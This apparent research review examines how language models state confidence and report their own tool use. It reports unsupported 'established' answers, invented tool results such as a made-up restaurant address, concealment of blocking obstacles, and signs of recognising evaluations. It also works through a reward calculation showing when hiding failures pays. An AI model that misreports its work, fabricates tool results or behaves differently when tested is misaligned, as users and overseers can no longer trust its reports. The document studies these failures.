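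An agent could learn to state accurate confidence levels without assessing its evidence. If it usually gets questions about birthplaces right and questions about obscure prizes wrong, it can state high confidence for the first kind and low confidence for the second. These levels can become inaccurate when the evidence changes. An agent trained on a clean copy of Wikipedia may learn that an answer stated in a passage is right nine times in ten, and then give the same 90% confidence to a planted falsehood.

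Research on models' internal workings partly explains what their stated confidence reflects. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces inflated confidence to a small group of components that respond little to whether the answer is correct and are poorly aligned with those that retrieve facts. Adjusting only the ten most important components greatly improved calibration. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that the model already contains a useful signal of uncertainty before training, and that training improves how it turns this signal into a stated confidence. After training, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, but a stated confidence still doesn't show what evidence supports an answer.

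Damani and colleagues' training data do encourage the model to consider the evidence, because a right answer is less likely when the relevant paragraphs have been removed. To check whether a search agent does this, a researcher could delete the passage that establishes an answer, have the agent answer again and compare the two confidences. If the confidence stays at 90%, either the model has memorised the answer or its confidence doesn't depend on the evidence. Repeating the test on facts that the model can't have memorised would distinguish between these explanations.

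## What models claim when a tool fails or goes unused

When an agent finishes a task, it may state how confident it is in its answer, but it also makes claims about its own work, such as that it checked a record, ran some code or found a file. A user who sees only the final message has to take these claims on trust.

### One call away from the evidence

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) tests whether a model will call an answer "established" without making the single tool call that could settle it. Each task gives a table of five candidates and a rule for which qualify. One relevant field is marked as not supplied. The model is told that this means unknown, not false, and that it must not make assumptions. It is also given the field's location and allowed one call to look it up. It must either name the only candidate who qualifies or answer "not established".

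In one case, a candidate needed three yeses to qualify. Lucas had all three, while Emma had two and a missing value. The model, Qwen3-32B, reasoned that if Emma's missing value were a yes, both would qualify. It then excluded her because it couldn't confirm the value, and presented Lucas as the established answer without making the tool call.

The missing value in each prompt can be filled in two ways, and the model can't tell which is correct. If Emma's missing value is no, the right answer is Lucas, but if it is yes, the right answer is "not established". A program can therefore detect an unsupported claim without knowing the hidden value, by trying every permitted value in the empty field. If the right answer changes, the visible evidence wasn't enough.

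The first experiment had 64 cases with a missing value. The model got the evidence in 41, answered "not established" in two, and made an unsupported claim in 21. Ten of those claims were wrong and eleven were right by accident. The program then requested the missing evidence for all 21 and let the model answer again. The model corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the eleven correct ones, which the evidence now supported. In another 32 cases the table was already complete, and the model's answers stayed correct even though the program gave it redundant evidence in 30 of those cases.

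This repaired answers after the model had given them. Bronder did not train the model, so it would be just as likely to skip the check next time. A reward based only on correctness would have given full marks to eleven of the 21 unsupported claims.

The task gives a model no good reason to guess, though. If the two completions are equally likely, a model that answers without calling the tool is right half the time, whether it names Lucas or says "not established". A model that calls the tool can be right every time. Even a reward for correctness alone would therefore favour the call, by 1 point to 0.5 on average, unless it also deducted more than half a point for using the tool.

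### New evidence or just another turn

The model might have changed its answers simply because it got a second chance. To test this, Bronder collected 512 new responses to 256 prompts, and 33 of the responses contained an unsupported claim. For each of these, the program returned to the point where the model had made the claim and continued from there three times, each time with a different tool response. The tool responses differed by a single character, a code whose meaning the prompt had explained.

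| What the tool returned | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against its claim | Withdrew 33 of 33 claims |
| Evidence for its claim | Kept 33 of 33 |
| No information | Kept 33 of 33 |

The evidence caused the change, since another turn alone had no effect. Bronder also changed the meanings of the codes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't have been reacting to a particular letter. The last row is worrying because the tool reached the right field and returned nothing, yet the model still called its answer established. Search-R1 behaved in much the same way when its search tool reported finding nothing reliable.

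It is hard to say how common the problem is, because the model made unsupported claims in 33% of cases in the first experiment but only 6% in the last. Of the 31 prompts that produced such a claim in the last experiment, 29 did so in only one of two attempts. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, called the tool in all 512 of its first responses, so there was nothing to repair. That may reflect good judgement or a habit of always calling, and Bronder didn't test it on complete tables to find out which. Both sets of tasks were artificial. The study also tested only whether a model withdraws a claim that is too strong, not whether it revises an overcautious "not established".

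The detection rule could also serve as a training reward, because it penalises lucky claims as well as wrong ones and needs no answer key. But like RLVB, it works only when a program can list every value the missing fact might take.

### Inventing a tool

Qwen3-32B had a real tool available but didn't use it. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied what models do when the tool they need doesn't exist. For each of 296 tools from an existing safety benchmark, they had a language model write a request that only that tool could fulfil, then removed the tool. In one setting the model being tested had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather.

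Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses. A response fails if it uses or invents a tool, or answers as though it had a result. It passes if it admits that the tool is unavailable, or merely explains how one would use such a tool. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to look up a restaurant with an address tool it didn't have, it replied that it had used the tool and found the restaurant at "123 Delicious St, Foodville". Yin and colleagues call this tool hallucination. (In tool-call hacking, by contrast, the calls are real.)

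They then trained the same model with ReCall, a reinforcement-learning method from the group behind ReSearch that rewards success on tasks requiring tools. The failure rate in both settings rose along with the reward during training. Next they trained the original model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using GRPO and no tools. Failures rose again, so practice with tools can't be the whole explanation.

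They also compared models that reason less with models that reason more. One comparison used a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning it had learned from the larger model's outputs. In the others, they switched on a model's built-in "thinking" mode.

| Comparison, less → more reasoning | Failed with no tool (%) | Failed with an irrelevant tool (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → DeepSeek-R1 distillation | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
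| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

Every figure rises, but some differences are tiny. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, is from 12 failures to 16 in 296 requests. The largest changes are in the first row, but the two models compared there differ in more than how much they reason.

### Reasoning or the reward?

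Yin and colleagues conclude that strengthening reasoning itself causes tool hallucination. The reward could also explain the results of their training experiments. ReCall rewards completing the task, and every problem in GSM8K has an answer, so neither kind of training rewards a model for saying that it can't do what the user asked. The same gap in the reward led search agents to stop abstaining.

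To separate the two explanations, someone could repeat Shi and colleagues' training with unanswerable maths problems and then run the tool benchmark. If the model reasoned better but still invented fewer tools, the reward would be the more likely cause. However, the reward can't explain the effect of switching thinking on, because that involves no training. Qwen3-8B's rise from 36.2% to 56.8% when the researchers did this is the best evidence for their view.

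The prompts probably inflate the failure rates too. In the examples from the setting without tools, the user asks for the missing tool by name, as though it existed. In the setting with an irrelevant tool, the system prompt includes instructions for calling functions but doesn't mention that the model may decline. As with the search agents, a model that never declines under such a prompt might decline if given the option.

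Yin and colleagues also compared the model's internal activations before and after the maths training. The similarity stayed above 0.9 on maths problems, where 1 means identical, but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. They take this as a sign that the training damages the model's handling of tools. But they tested only maths problems and tool requests, so the activations may have changed about as much on any input unlike maths.

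### The price of two remedies

Yin and colleagues tried to fix the ReCall agent in two ways. They added a line to the prompt telling the model not to use any tool it hadn't explicitly been given. They also trained it with DPO, the preference training method used as a baseline for MASH. When the tool was missing, the preferred response said so and the rejected one made up a result. When the tool was available, the preferred response used it and the rejected one refused.

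| Version | Failed with no tool (%) | Failed with an irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCall agent | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With the extra instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| After DPO | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

The instruction had almost no effect. DPO helped a good deal but reduced the agent's reward on ordinary tool tasks by about a quarter. Even after DPO, the agent failed more often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had before any of this training, when its failure rates were 34.8% and 54.7%.

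Yin and colleagues describe this as a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability, but one instruction and one round of DPO are weak evidence for that claim. They applied both remedies after reinforcement learning had already produced the habit, and they didn't try including tasks with missing tools in the reinforcement learning itself. The experiments with rewards for abstaining suggest that this would also reduce accuracy somewhat, though the size of the reduction depended heavily on the design.

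### What OpenAI measures

Commercial models have made the same kind of false claim. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 had claimed to run code when it had no tool for doing so. OpenAI now tests for such claims before release.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two of these tests. The first gives a model coding tasks that tend to elicit dishonesty, and counts misleading statements in its final message about completed actions, tool access, verification or work still running in the background. The second disables the search tool, gives the model a task that would normally need it, and counts the final messages that don't acknowledge that the tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra, and failed to acknowledge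 the missing search tool ten times as often.

The company ran both tests without the instructions against deception that its products include, and it warns that the rates on the coding test don't reflect ordinary use. To get closer to ordinary use, it took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's records and had each model write the next turn. A monitoring model flagged 13.6% of Astra's turns for minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating confidence or success, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. Astra's turns were flagged less often than Sol's for deception and concealed uncertainty, among other things.

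Some of the improvement may come from Astra recognising that it was being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, but this check would miss any awareness that the models didn't express in their written reasoning.

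If the results hold up, they are evidence against the idea that better reasoning must bring more false claims about tools, since Astra is the more capable model. They don't show what caused the difference, because OpenAI changed many parts of the training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

Progress hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of the company's alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception" and lists the omissions among its main safety findings.

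Failing to mention an obstacle is less blatant than inventing an address, but it can mislead just as badly. If an agent summarises a year's accounts without mentioning that one month's file was missing, the user will think the summary covers the whole year, even if every sentence in it is true.

According to OpenAI, extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. By contrast, the ReCall agent kept inventing tools after being told not to. The GPT-6.2 models can evidently report obstacles when told to, so the fault seems to lie in their default behaviour, which developers still get if they use the models without those instructions.

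Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, is less reassured by the unchanged scores. He expects such tests to become more misleading over time and the challenge to grow, so he thinks an unchanged score means falling behind. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model mentions missing files more reliably when it detects signs of a test, it could omit them more often in real use than in the tests.

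### Why a model might leave out the obstacle

OpenAI doesn't publish the rewards it uses to train these models, so any account of why GPT-6.2 doesn't mention obstacles is conjecture. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions, but doesn't say how the training scored an honest report of failure.

It is easy to see how a reward could have this effect. Suppose a grader reads the agent's final report and gives 1 point for work that looks complete. A report that admits an obstacle earns h, and one that the grader catches hiding an obstacle loses λ. If the chance of being caught is c, hiding the obstacle earns 1 − c(1 + λ) on average, so it pays when

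c < (1 − h) / (1 + λ).

If an honest report of failure earns nothing and a report caught hiding the obstacle also scores 0, hiding it has a higher expected reward unless the grader catches every case. If honesty earns half a point and detected concealment loses one point, concealment has a higher expected reward only when the grader catches fewer than one case in four. A developer could therefore reduce the incentive to conceal failures by rewarding honest reports more, penalising concealment or giving the grader the full trajectory. Rewarding admissions of failure too much would again encourage agents to give up early.

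A more innocent explanation is brevity. OpenAI advertises the new models as getting better results with fewer output tokens, and a model that has learned to be brief may drop the sentence about the missing file along with other details. If brevity is the cause, asking for a longer report should make the model mention the obstacles, and it should omit harmless details just as often. If the model has learned that mentioning obstacles lowers its score, it should omit them more often than harmless details, even in long reports.

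Developers can also directly train models to report what they did. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. These reports are most useful when the final output looks correct, because the user then has no other reason to suspect a problem.
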